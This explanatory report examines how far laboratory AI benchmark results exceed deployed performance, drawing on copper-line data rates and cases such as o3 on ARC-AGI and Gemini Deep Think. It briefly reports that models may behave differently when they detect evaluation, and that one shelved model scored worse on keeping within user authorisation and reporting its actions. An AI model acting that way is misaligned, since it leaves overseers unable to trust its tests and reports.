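# From Laboratory Result to Deployed Service: How Far Should AI Capability Claims Be Discounted?

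## What is a laboratory result, and what would count as deployed performance?

An AI capability result measures how well an AI system does a task, such as answering chemistry questions or repairing faulty software. Most published results come from controlled conditions. The tester picks the version of the system, decides how much computing power to use on each problem, chooses tasks with clear answers and has a program mark the answers. Customers then use the system on work that nobody prepared for it, where it may perform worse than the published result and occasionally performs better.

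The mismatch between laboratory results and deployed performance is older than AI (telephone engineers encountered it with record data rates on copper lines), but it now matters a good deal because companies and governments rely partly on test scores when deciding whether to release a system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare, says that tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in the world, and calls this an "evaluation gap".

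### The parts of a test

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It takes in text or other data and produces an answer. One example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company OpenAI sells access to. Few customers use a model on its own. Most buy a system, in which a developer has combined the model with other parts, such as a chat window.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI systems. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the system has to fix reported problems in popular Python software projects. An automated grader, a program that marks an AI system's output, runs software tests on each repair and accepts it only if the tests that failed before now pass and no others have broken. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this grading in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Where no such check exists, as with a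 research summary, testers often have a second model mark the answer against written criteria.

Automated marking is cheap and quick. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such tests as useful to organisations short of time or expertise, but acknowledges that they cannot serve every purpose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that automating draws testers towards measuring whatever a machine can score, which may be a stand-in for what they care about.

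The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and passes it the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, is a harness that lets a Claude model work on a programmer's files. An "agent" is a model that acts through tools over many steps. Anthropic points out that a test of an agent measures the harness and the model together.

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much computation a model uses before it answers. In OpenAI's developer guide, the settings run from "none" to "max", and "medium" is the default for several models. A configuration is the combination of model version, harness, reasoning effort and tools used in a test or a product. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort inside a coding agent is a different configuration from the same model at low effort in a shop's customer-service chat.

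Ordinary subscribers set part of the configuration themselves, perhaps without noticing. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, a help page for its chat service, explains that each model has a default effort level and that a higher one uses the subscriber's allowance faster. Capability can also vary with the company hosting the model. According to the International Network's guide, two hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the model's numbers at lower precision.

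### The ceiling and the field

Testers rarely accept the first score they get. They adjust prompts, tools and settings to get the best performance from a model, for example by rewording an instruction that it keeps misreading. This is called elicitation, and testers who do it risk fitting the set-up to the particular questions. The International Network's guide proposes, as a starting point, examining two to five questions by hand, using 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run.

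The laboratory ceiling is the best result a system has reached under controlled conditions chosen by the tester. If a company tests three configurations and they score 48%, 55% and 60%, the ceiling is 60%. Despite its name, the ceiling is only a record, and another tester with a better harness may beat it.

Deployed performance is how well the version on sale does its users' own tasks, under their conditions. If a law firm's staff put 200 questions from their cases to the research tool they subscribe to, and 140 of the answers are right, the tool's deployed accuracy is 70%.

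Much of what is called real-world testing falls between a laboratory result and deployed performance. NIST (2025) distinguishes "model testing", which uses a pre-defined set of prompts, from "field testing", in which people interact with an application in realistic settings. In NIST's pilot study, the field testers followed assigned scenarios, such as planning a meal around a dietary restriction. This usefully brings real people into the test, but the evaluators still choose the tasks.

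### Three claims that one score can stand for

Suppose a company announces that its system solves 60% of a benchmark. From the most cautious reading to the boldest, this could mean that the system can do so under some conditions, that the product on sale does so, or that users get this result in their work. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on what measurements of deployed systems can prove, says readers of any score should ask, "What claim does this measurement support, under which conditions, and with what assumptions?"

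One well-run test can establish what a system is able to do, and for some purposes that is enough. An official who wants to know whether a model could ever help an attacker needs to know the most it can do, rather than what the average customer experiences. Even so, the claim has a limited scope. NIST's *New Report* (2026), on the statistics of testing, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all similar questions. An estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the questions in the set are only a sample. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without enough evidence to conclude that they differ on similar questions in general.

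Whether a claim about the product is true depends on which configuration customers receive and what they ask it to do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, notes that scores depend heavily on the prompt, the harness and the amount of computation, and that all of these often differ from those used in deployed products. Checking the claim therefore requires testing the shipped configuration on tasks like the customers' own.

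Claims about users' results need evidence about people. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose to measure what they call utility, the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used the system:

U = C_after − C_before

Here C stands for a list of indicators, such as the quality of a person's decisions or how much they remember later. "Before" can mean the person's ability before they ever used the system, in which case U measures lasting learning or loss of skill. It can also mean their unaided ability at the same moment, in which case U measures immediate help. The more common word is uplift, which means the difference that access to an AI system makes to a person's results. A clerk who fills in 70% of forms correctly alone and 80% with an assistant has an uplift of 10 percentage points.

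How much a product improves a user's work depends on the user as well as on the product's accuracy. An assistant that is right 60% of the time may add nothing for someone who would have been right 60% of the time anyway, but a great deal for someone who can tell at a glance which answers are wrong. So anyone reporting deployed performance has to specify whether the figure measures the product's output or the work the user finally hands in.

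It is tempting to cover the distance from benchmark to user by lining up separate studies, one for each step. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that sound studies do not automatically make a sound chain. He writes the principle as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, Warr means that the evidence justifies an inference well enough for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference that runs through both. Take legal work. One study may test a bare model on questions about a text supplied with each question. Another may examine memos that a search-equipped product drafted and lawyers then reviewed. Both concern "legal reasoning", and yet the result of the benchmark study is not the starting point of the memo study. For the two to join, they must match in the thing tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and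 the period, or someone must supply separate evidence for each mismatch.

Reynolds is also right that a firm with a good study of its own memos may not need the benchmark. So the only people who need a discount are buyers who have not yet bought, and officials or forecasters who have only a laboratory figure.

### Five places where the figures can part

The shipped version may differ from the tested one. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, and a customer may run the tested model at a lower effort setting. The harness may differ too. A tester can build one to suit the benchmark, or use a plain one that is worse than the product's.

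The marking standard also differs between the laboratory and deployment. A grader that runs software tests accepts any code that passes them, whereas the engineer who has to maintain the code may send it back. Users affect results too. Benchmark prompts are complete, but people type half a request, forget to attach the file, or misread a good answer. They also catch mistakes that a benchmark would have counted against the system.

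Working conditions cover the rest, including unfamiliar inputs and uncontrolled surroundings. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* stresses that users, environments and the ways a system fails keep changing after release, so figures measured in the field also go out of date. The test itself may also affect the result, because models sometimes behave differently when cues in the input suggest they are being evaluated.

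Marking differs from the other four factors because a stricter marker can halve the score of the same output. A change of version or harness alters the system, and a change of user or surroundings alters its circumstances. To find out how much of a gap comes from marking, someone has to mark the same output twice, once by each standard.

### Gap, ratio and discount

In this report, L is the laboratory result and F is the field result, both in per cent. The gap is L − F, in percentage points. The field-to-laboratory ratio, F ÷ L, is the share of the laboratory result that remains in the field. The discount, 1 − (F ÷ L), is the share a reader should take off the laboratory result.

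If a hypothetical system solves 60% of tasks in the laboratory and 30% in the field, the gap is 30 points, the ratio is 0.5 and the discount is 50%. A second hypothetical system that drops from 90% to 60% has the same 30-point gap, but it keeps two thirds of its laboratory result, so its discount is 33%.

| Laboratory | Field | Gap | Ratio | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 30 points | 0.50 | 50% |
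| 90% | 60% | 30 points | 0.67 | 33% |
| 60% | 78% | −18 points | 1.30 | −30% |

The discount is based on successes, but a reader who worries about failures may also want to know how much they increase. In the system that drops from 90% to 60%, failures rise fourfold, from 10% to 40% of tasks. In the one that drops from 60% to 30%, they rise from 40% to 70%, which is less than double. The first system has the smaller discount but the larger relative rise in failures, and a hospital may care more about the rise in failures.

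The bottom row of the table has a negative discount, which means the field result is higher than the laboratory result. This can come from the task mix, the shares of different kinds of task in a benchmark or in a user's work. For example, a product that solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones scores 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. In an office where four tasks in five are easy, the same product with the same settings solves 78%.

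Ratios for successive steps can be multiplied if each step starts where the previous one ended. If the shipped configuration scores 48% on a benchmark where the ceiling is 60%, and its customers get 30% on their own tasks, the two ratios are 0.8 and 0.625, and their product is 0.5. If the 0.625 had come from a different product with different customers, multiplying the ratios would be a guess, for the reason Reynolds gives.

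This arithmetic is meaningful only if both figures define success in the same way. The tasks may differ, since the comparison is partly meant to show the effect of that difference. Suppose a system succeeds on 75% of attempts, each independent of the others. Given three tries at a task, it succeeds at least once about 98% of the time, and all three times about 42% of the time. Comparing a laboratory figure based on at least one success in three tries (98%) with a field figure based on a single try (75%) would give a discount of 24%, even though the system performed identically in both places.

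A summary score can obscure the mismatch. In NIST's pilot, a meal-planning application scored 6.30 in model testing and 2.80 in field testing, on a ten-point scale where higher is worse. These scores are not directly comparable, because the field score averages trained annotators' labels with the testers' own impressions, while the model-testing score uses only annotators' labels. On annotators' labels alone, the field score is 3.56, which is still better than the model-testing score but by a smaller margin.

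## What happened to record data rates on copper telephone lines?

Data rates on telephone lines avoid the problem NIST had with two scoring schemes, because a megabit per second (Mbit/s, a million binary digits, or bits, per second) is the same quantity in a laboratory as in a home. Copper lines therefore allow a fairly clean comparison between laboratory results and deployed service. Customers never received a record rate from 2014, but in another case, which began in the 1950s, they eventually received far higher rates than the early experiments had achieved.

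### Ten gigabits over thirty metres

In July 2014 Bell Labs, then the research arm of the equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent, announced a record of 10 Gbit/s (10,000 Mbit/s) over ordinary telephone wire, in an announcement carried by the trade magazine Broadband Communities. The engineers took standard cable from a European operator, shortened the distance to 30 metres, and sent data over two pairs of wires at once, a technique called bonding. Their prototype, XG-FAST, used frequencies up to 500 MHz.

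They also sent 1 Gbit/s in each direction over a single 70-metre pair, using 350 MHz. The company's notes to its comparison chart describe one result as "reproducing real-world conditions of distance and copper quality" and another only as "laboratory conditions". Nokia's *A history of the copper telephone line* makes clear that the realistic one was the 70-metre test. Alcatel-Lucent was fairly candid about the difference. It proposed a 1 Gbit/s service to telephone companies and presented the 10 Gbit/s result as a demonstration of how far the technique could go.

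Customers at the time had much less. The table combines Nokia's dates with the figures in the 2014 announcement.

| Technology | Year | Data rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADSL | 1999 | 6 Mbit/s | Mass-market service |
| VDSL2 | 2007 | 50 Mbit/s | First commercial deployments |
| VDSL2 with vectoring | 2011 | 100 Mbit/s | First commercial product |
| G.fast | Due in 2015 | Up to 500 Mbit/s | 100 metres |
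| XG-FAST | 2014 | 1 Gbit/s each way | Prototype, one pair, 70 metres |
| XG-FAST | 2014 | 10 Gbit/s | Prototype, two pairs, 30 metres |

The fastest established service reached 1% of the record rate, a discount of 99%. Using G.fast, the standard that XG-FAST extended, for the comparison would have reduced the discount to 95%. Neither figure is a good measure of XG-FAST's engineering, because the record and the services used different lengths and numbers of wires. Most of the discount comes from the longer distances the services had to cover.

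### Why the rate falls

A signal loses power as it travels along a wire. Engineers measure this loss, called attenuation, in decibels (dB), where each 10 dB is a tenfold drop in power. The loss in decibels is proportional to the wire's length, so the power falls exponentially with distance. If a wire loses 20 dB over 30 metres at some frequency, one hundredth of the power arrives. Over 70 metres, the same wire loses about 47 dB at that frequency, and only one part in 46,000 arrives.

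High frequencies weaken faster than low ones over copper. In the Bell Labs test, nothing above 350 MHz got through 70 metres of cable, so the extra frequencies that had helped at 30 metres were useless at that length.

The effect on the data rate follows from a formula that Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published in 1948:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a line can carry data with as few errors as one likes. B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. The formula assumes steady random noise and the same S/N throughout the band. For a real cable, engineers split the band into narrow slices, apply the formula to each, and add up the results.

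Widening the band raises the limit in direct proportion, as long as the signal still gets through. Strengthening the signal helps much less, because the limit depends on the logarithm of 1 + S/N. Once the signal is well above the noise, doubling its power adds only about one bit per second for each hertz. Record-setters therefore use more bandwidth. But at frequencies where no signal gets through, S/N is zero, so the logarithm is also zero and more bandwidth adds nothing.

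At 30 metres, each pair carried 5 Gbit/s in 500 MHz, or 10 bits per second per hertz. By Shannon's formula, that requires a signal roughly a thousand times as strong as the noise. At 70 metres, the single pair carried 2 Gbit/s, counting both directions, in 350 MHz. This is under 6 bits per second per hertz, so the longer wire reduced both the bandwidth and the data rate per hertz.

Other people's traffic makes matters worse. Signals leak between neighbouring pairs in a cable, and one household's download becomes noise on the next household's line. This is crosstalk. Vectoring, which operators could already buy in 2011, reduces it by working out the leakage and sending a signal that cancels it. Alcatel-Lucent acknowledged that its tests took no account of crosstalk, or of the quality and thickness of the wire. (The last point sits awkwardly beside the note about realistic copper quality.)

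### Could anyone buy it?

There is no sign that anyone ever sold XG-FAST. A company spokesperson quoted in Telecompaper's *Bell Labs sets record with 10 Gbps over copper* (2014) expected development to take at least three years, plus time for standardisation. Each connection also cost too much, because analogue components get much more expensive at higher frequencies.

Two years later the technology was still in the laboratory. Nokia, which had by then bought Alcatel-Lucent, reached 8 Gbit/s in a trial with nbn, the company building Australia's national broadband network. Advanced Television's *Nokia, nbn complete XG-FAST trials* (2016) describes G.fast as commercially available and XG-FAST as a possible asset for future upgrades. Converge Digest reported that the Austrian operator A1 ran a test in Vienna, again over 30 metres of cable, and predicted that existing wiring would bring customers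 very fast broadband "in the near future". Nokia's G.fast boxes for customers' homes work at 106 or 212 MHz, well below the frequencies used to set the record.

The main difficulty was that copper reaches these speeds only over short distances, so optical fibre has to run almost to the door. Even in laboratory tests, gigabit speeds required fibre within about 100 metres of the user, according to Light Reading's *G.fast, GPON & the Future of Gigabit Services*, and the record required it within 30 metres. An operator that has brought fibre that close may as well take it indoors, unless the last few metres are unusually expensive.

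Alcatel-Lucent argued that copper was often the better choice because installing fibre requires workers to enter every home. This was reasonable, but fibre kept improving. Light Reading describes operators starting to move from 1 Gbit/s fibre systems to ones designed for 10 Gbit/s and beyond. The consultancy Analysys Mason lists nbn among the members of a group promoting fibre at 25 Gbit/s. After all the expense, a copper product that matched the record would have offered only what fibre was about to offer anyway.

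Fast copper found customers in blocks of flats. Nokia's *Achieving full Gigabit FTTH coverage with G.fast* cites the cost of new cabling in such buildings and the social and legal barriers that sometimes prevent it. Advanced Television's *Nokia delivers five-fold speed boost for NetCologne* (2020) reported that the German operator was using G.fast to extend its fibre network inside buildings at up to 1 Gbit/s. These flats have short wires with fibre close by, so their conditions are much closer to the laboratory's than those of a remote rural house.

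NetCologne's rate was a tenth of the 2014 record, a discount of 90%. But it matched the 1 Gbit/s that Telekom Austria had reached in 2013 in the first trial of G.fast, the technology NetCologne was selling, so measured from that trial the discount was zero. Both calculations favour the service, because they use the advertised maximum of "up to 1 Gbit/s", and many subscribers may get less.

### Sending data down a line built for speech

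The earlier case began when computers needed to exchange data over long distances and the telephone network was the obvious way to connect them. The Bell System, a group of companies led by AT&T, ran most American telephones. Its 1957 study, *Transmission Aspects of Data Transmission Service Using Private Line Voice Telephone Channels*, warned that a network designed for speech might require compromises. Three years earlier, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found out what some of these compromises were.

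Harrington, Rosen and Spaeth (1954), in *Some Results on the Transmission of Pulses over Telephone Lines*, reported experiments at Lincoln Laboratory on leased telephone circuits. They sent a single sharp pulse down about 300 miles of line. It came out as a long ringing waveform because its middle frequencies arrived before the lowest and highest, an effect called delay distortion. When pulses follow one another closely, the late parts of one run into the next, and the receiver can no longer separate them.

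Harrington and colleagues concluded that frequencies below 500 and above 2,000 hertz were unusable for data on these lines. The simplest method would carry about 800 bits per second in the remaining band. They raised the rate to 1,600 by suppressing most of one of the two mirror-image halves of the modulated signal.

Lines also weaken some frequencies more than others, which changes the shape of a pulse. This is called attenuation distortion. J. M. Wier explained in the Bell Laboratories Record (1960) that listeners can hear this uneven loss, so ordinary maintenance sometimes corrected it. But the ear barely notices whether one part of a sound arrives a millisecond after another. Nobody complained about delay distortion, so designers tolerated it and repair crews left it alone.

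Impulse noise is a brief, strong disturbance caused, for instance, by lightning or the switching relays in an exchange. Someone on the telephone hears a click and still understands the word, but at 1,600 bits per second a five-millisecond click covers eight bits. Harrington and colleagues observed that the line smoothed an impulse into something very like a data pulse, which could appear as a false bit or cancel a real one. Raising the signal above its normal level hardly helped, because many impulses were more than twice as large as the data pulses.

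The researchers sent the same 31-bit word around two circuits from the same network 180,000 times an hour and counted a word as wrong if any bit had changed when it returned. One circuit produced 6.5 wrong words an hour, or about one in 28,000. The other produced 2,688, or one in 67, which is more than 400 times as many. They had chosen the bad circuit because it was noisy, and they judged from watching many other lines that most would come closer to the good one.

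The Bell System needed a larger sample before selling a service on dialled calls, because each call takes a different route. Alexander, Gryb and Nast (1960) reported the results of its survey in *Capabilities of the Telephone Network for Data Transmission*. The testers sent data at 600 and 1,200 bits per second over local calls and long-distance calls of up to 3,000 miles. *Further Analysis of Errors Reported in 'Capabilities of the Telephone Network'* (1962) gives the number of calls analysed as 1,010.

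Steady background noise mattered little. It stayed at least 10 dB below the signal on 99% of calls, according to Bartow (1965) in *Testing of Digital Data Transmission Systems*, a US Army review of such tests. The survey covered a thousand real calls, but Bartow noted that the surveyors had discarded faulty runs. This biased their data against dropouts, the moments when the signal vanishes altogether. Morris, a later analyst, still traced some of the remaining errors to dropouts.

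Laboratory tests left out dropouts, which are interruptions too short for people talking on the line to notice. In English tests that Bartow summarises, a receiver in the laboratory got fewer than one digit in 100,000 wrong with the signal only 9 dB above the noise. Real circuits were quieter than that, but dropouts probably caused as much trouble on them as all other interference combined.

A few bad days could also dominate an average. A 5,000-mile loop through the Hawaiian submarine cable, running at 1,300 bits per second, averaged 3.55 errors per million bits. Excluding four days when people or equipment failed, the average was 0.14. Bartow therefore preferred to know how errors were spread over time. A user sending short messages can tolerate one unusable hour a week more easily than a wrong bit in every message, even if the averages are equal.

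The service arrived at the rate that the surveyors had tested. By 1964 AT&T was offering a modem, a device that turns data into tones and back, for up to 1,200 bits per second on dialled calls. It ran at up to 1,800 on private lines that the company had adjusted for data, according to AT&T's *Data Sets 202C and 202D Interface Specification* (1964). Compared with Lincoln Laboratory's 1,600, that was a 25% discount on dialled calls, while private lines were 13% faster. The 1954 experiments had used real telephone circuits with their faults included, so few new problems could arise in deployment.

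### How far below the limit?

Shannon's formula shows how much room remained. Take a telephone line with 3,000 hertz of bandwidth and a signal 30 dB above the noise, so that S/N is 1,000:

C = 3,000 × log₂(1,001) ≈ 3,000 × 9.97 ≈ 29,900 bits per second

A signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB is realistic. In the long-distance tests in Bartow's review, noise was 25 to 35 dB below the signal, which would put the limit somewhere between 25,000 and 35,000 bits per second.

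In 1960 Wier considered about 1,500 bits per second practical on a voice channel, or 5% of the limit. Special methods could raise this to about 3,000, but they were more expensive and tolerated less noise. Delay distortion accounts for part of the shortfall because it reduces the usable band to 1,500 hertz, which halves the limit. Impulses and dropouts account for more, since the formula assumes steady noise and these are intermittent.

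Modifying the whole network for data would have been too expensive when nearly all its traffic was speech. *Data Transmission Over Telephone Circuits*, a declassified article from the US National Security Agency, describes correcting the signal in the equipment at the ends of the line instead. An equaliser delays the frequencies that arrive early and reduces the ones that arrive too strong, until they all match. This restores the pulses' shape and makes the edges of the band usable.

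A cleaner line also lets each pulse carry more bits. A signal with two possible states carries one bit per pulse, one with four states carries two, and one with sixteen carries four. The states get closer together as their number rises, and equalisation reduces the distortion enough for the receiver to distinguish them.

Machines can correct errors that equalisers cannot prevent, such as those caused by lightning, by detecting them and resending the damaged block. Bartow calculated that a good error-detecting code could let through about one undetected error in 30 years of continuous transmission at 1,200 bits per second. This protection usually reduced the data rate by no more than half.

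Some obstacles were even easier to fix. In most European countries, telephone authorities sent pulses down the line every few minutes to meter the cost of a call, and each burst caused several hundred errors. Nobody could have predicted this from a laboratory result, because no laboratory line would have carried metering pulses, but a simple filter at the receiver eliminated the errors.

Rates rose substantially after that. An army data set reached 5,400 bits per second over 530 miles of private cable, in tests lasting about four hours each. Nokia dates Bell's second-generation modems, which ran at 19,200 bits per second, to 1978. The Lenkurt Demodulator (1980), an equipment maker's newsletter, reports that some modems could reach the same rate on voice-grade lines.

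| Year | System | Bits per second | Share of 29,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Lincoln Laboratory, leased lines | 1,600 | 5% |
| 1960 | Standard methods on a voice channel | 1,500 | 5% |
| 1960 | Special methods on a voice channel | 3,000 | 10% |
| 1964 | AT&T modem, dialled calls | 1,200 | 4% |
| By 1965 | Army data set, private cable | 5,400 | 18% |
| 1978 | Second-generation Bell modem | 19,200 | 64% |

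The percentages refer to the example line, and real lines differed from it and from one another. Still, engineers had closed over 60% of the gap between the practical rate of 1960 and the limit without replacing the wires.

### How far does the comparison go?

XG-FAST depended on a copper line only thirty metres long, which most customers did not have and could not get cheaply. The building and the street outside determine the line's length, and a better modem cannot change it. Delay distortion, by contrast, could be corrected with equipment at each end of the line. A laboratory result that depends on a condition like line length deserves a lasting discount, while the discount for a correctable fault should shrink as the engineering improves.

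Whether a service can reproduce laboratory conditions depends partly on money. An operator could have put fibre within 30 metres of every home, which would have made the record conditions ordinary. In AI, a very large computing budget for each question resembles the short wire, because a company could supply it to everyone but few customers would pay for it. A missing connection to a firm's files is more like delay distortion, because the problem is largely gone once someone builds the connection.

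The comparison is weaker beyond this point. An engineer in 1960 could calculate that the practical rate was about a twentieth of the limit, and so knew there was much left to gain. No formula gives the largest share of a law firm's work that an AI system could do, so when a system does worse in the firm than in the laboratory, nobody can calculate in advance how much of the difference better engineering would recover.

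The relation between distance and data rate on copper is also known, so an engineer can estimate a line's rate from its length, thickness and noise before anyone connects a modem. For AI, there is no agreed measure of how much working conditions in an office differ from those in a benchmark, let alone a curve showing how performance falls as that difference grows.

Losses along a wire can be added. If one stretch of cable loses 10 dB and the next loses 15 dB, the two together lose 25 dB, provided the joint is sound. Losses found in separate AI studies can rarely be combined this simply, as Reynolds argued, so a buyer of AI cannot calculate the total loss from its parts and has to measure it end to end.

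## Do customers get the model that set the record?

Customers often get a different model from the one that set the record, sometimes under the same name. The clearest case is OpenAI's o3, because one outside organisation tested both the version OpenAI demonstrated and the version it sold. It used the same benchmark and marking both times, so the gap between the scores shows how much worse the sold version performed.

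### Two models called o3

The benchmark was ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet created in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts and no credit for a partly correct answer. People find this fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried one private set scored 97% and 98%.

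ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the benchmark, keeps 100 puzzles unpublished for testing commercial models. In December 2024 it tested a preview of o3 on them, using two computing budgets chosen by OpenAI. The preview scored 75.7% with six runs at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 runs, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%.

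OpenAI put o3 on sale the following April. In the tests that ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) covers, the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Measured from the larger preview run, the discount is 53% at low effort and 39% at medium. Measured from the smaller run, it is 46% and 30%. (With only 100 puzzles, luck could move any of these scores by several points, but hardly by 20.)

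OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the model it was selling was different from the preview it had demonstrated. The released model accepted images as well as text, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, which gave it different strengths and weaknesses. It could not use as much computation as the preview had. OpenAI had trained the preview on ARC puzzles but had not directly trained the released model on them, although the released model's training data from the web probably included some.

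Increasing the preview's runs from six to 1,024 added about 12 points, so the reduction in computation accounts for about a third of the fall from 87.5% to 53%. The other 23 points are the gap between the six-run preview and the released model at medium effort. No experiment has measured how much of that gap comes from training, tuning or any further difference in computation.

OpenAI may have trained the record-setting model only on ARC puzzles meant for practice. ARC Prize's December post says that OpenAI used 75% of the public training set. Its April post says 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which would have to include puzzles meant for testing, because only 400 of the dataset's 1,000 puzzles are for training (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*). The December wording is more specific and more plausible. Still, ARC Prize had not tested a version without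 this training when it published the record, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped.

### The 82% that did not count

The released o3 also had a high-effort setting, at which it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. In most of the other cases it timed out or failed to respond. It got 82% of the 37 right, which is close to the preview's record but leaves out the puzzles it didn't answer.

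ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the 37 puzzles were not a fair sample. The answers that came back first were right more often than the later ones, and the puzzles without an answer tended to be ones that models using less computation also failed. The 82% is therefore a score on easier-than-average puzzles.

About 30 of the answers returned were correct. The true score could therefore be anywhere from 30%, if every missing answer would have been wrong, to 93%, if every one would have been right. That range is too wide to compare the product with the preview. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* follow the usual rule of counting missing answers as wrong, but that would have given high effort a lower score than low effort, mainly because of the timeouts.

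The partial scores would also rank OpenAI's smaller o4-mini above o3. At high effort, o4-mini answered 29 puzzles and got 89% of them right. At medium effort, where nearly all the answers came back, o4-mini scored 42% and o3 scored 53%. Seven answers were missing from o3's medium run, but counting them as wrong lowered its score by at most seven points, so that score is still usable.

### Gold in July, bronze in August

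Google also sold a weaker version of a model that had set a record, and said so when it released that version. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The contest's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

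The model worked within the contestants' 4.5-hour limit, but it had substantial help that a subscriber typing in a problem does not supply. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes extra training on proofs and multi-step problems, a collection of good worked solutions, and general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions.

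Eleven days later, Google began selling Deep Think (Willison, 2025, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*). Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes the product as a faster variation of the winning model and says it reached bronze level in the company's internal evaluation. Google shared the gold version with a small group of mathematicians and academics. Even customers on Google's most expensive individual plan, which cost $249.99 a month according to VentureBeat, did not get the record-setting model, and they were limited to a fixed number of prompts a day.

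The gap looks larger in medals than in marks. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* gives the product's score as 61%, by Google's own marking, compared with 83% for the gold-medal version. That is a discount of 27%.

Epoch AI, a research group, doubts that the 61% means much. Five of that year's problems were easy or middling by Olympiad standards and one was extremely hard. Every AI system that reached gold got full marks on the five and nothing on the sixth, so the paper was poor at separating strong systems. Epoch AI then gave the product two harder problems from 2024, ten times each, and it never solved either. These failures say something about the product's limits, but not about what it had lost, because Epoch AI did not have the gold version to compare. (Google commissioned the evaluation, and Epoch AI kept editorial control.)

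### Why companies ship less than they show

Computation is expensive, and the last few points of a record cost the most. ARC Prize estimates that the preview of o3 cost $26 a puzzle with six runs and $4,560 with 1,024. It had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues fit a formula to the systems with known costs:

Accuracy = α + β log₁₀(Cost), with β ≈ 0.15

This means each tenfold rise in cost goes with a gain of about 15 percentage points. The preview gained much less than that. Its cost rose 175-fold, a little over two tenfold rises, and it gained 12 points, or about 5 per tenfold rise.

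Heavy computation also takes time. The preview averaged 1.3 minutes per puzzle with six runs and 13.8 minutes with 1,024, while Google says its gold-medal model takes hours on complex problems. Chollet and colleagues give an extreme example from later models, in which Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) to reason about a puzzle and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same one. Few people would wait for that much reasoning in a chat window, or pay for it when the faster model could solve the puzzle.

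Some businesses will wait longer for a response. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in use or in pilots. Two thirds of these systems could take minutes or longer to respond. In interviews, teams whose agents support doctors or senior engineers said the running cost was negligible compared with those experts' pay. Cost and delay therefore give companies more reason to limit a mass-market chat service than a specialist tool.

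A company also has to tune a product for everyone who buys it. VentureBeat quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google describing the version of Deep Think that went on sale as "faster and more optimized for daily use". Such tuning may lower a model's score on grid puzzles while improving its answers to the questions customers ask. If that happened with o3, its fall from 87.5% to 53% overstates what users lost. Neither ARC Prize nor Epoch AI tested for this.

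Safety concerns can stop a release altogether. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its programming product, Codex, the next month. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it kept to what the user had authorised and whether it reported the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Customers cannot use an unreleased model, so for them any capability score it achieved has a discount of 100%.

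The businesses that build on a model often restrict it further. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of the deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The interviews suggest that teams deliberately gave up some capability to get a system they could control. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 used proprietary models, so most had access to the best models on the market. A benchmark that lets an agent run for hundreds of steps would measure capability that these users never see. Pan and colleagues found many respondents through their own professional networks, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the overall pattern.

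Upgrades can also arrive late because developers write prompts and tests around one model's behavior, and a newer model may break them. Some of the interviewed teams therefore kept old models running alongside new ones, so a better model can be available for months before a particular firm's staff use it.

### How long until a product catches up?

The discount on o3 was accurate in April 2025 but badly out of date by December. When a discount changes this fast, it can be more useful to measure the delay between a record and the first day customers can buy a model that matches it.

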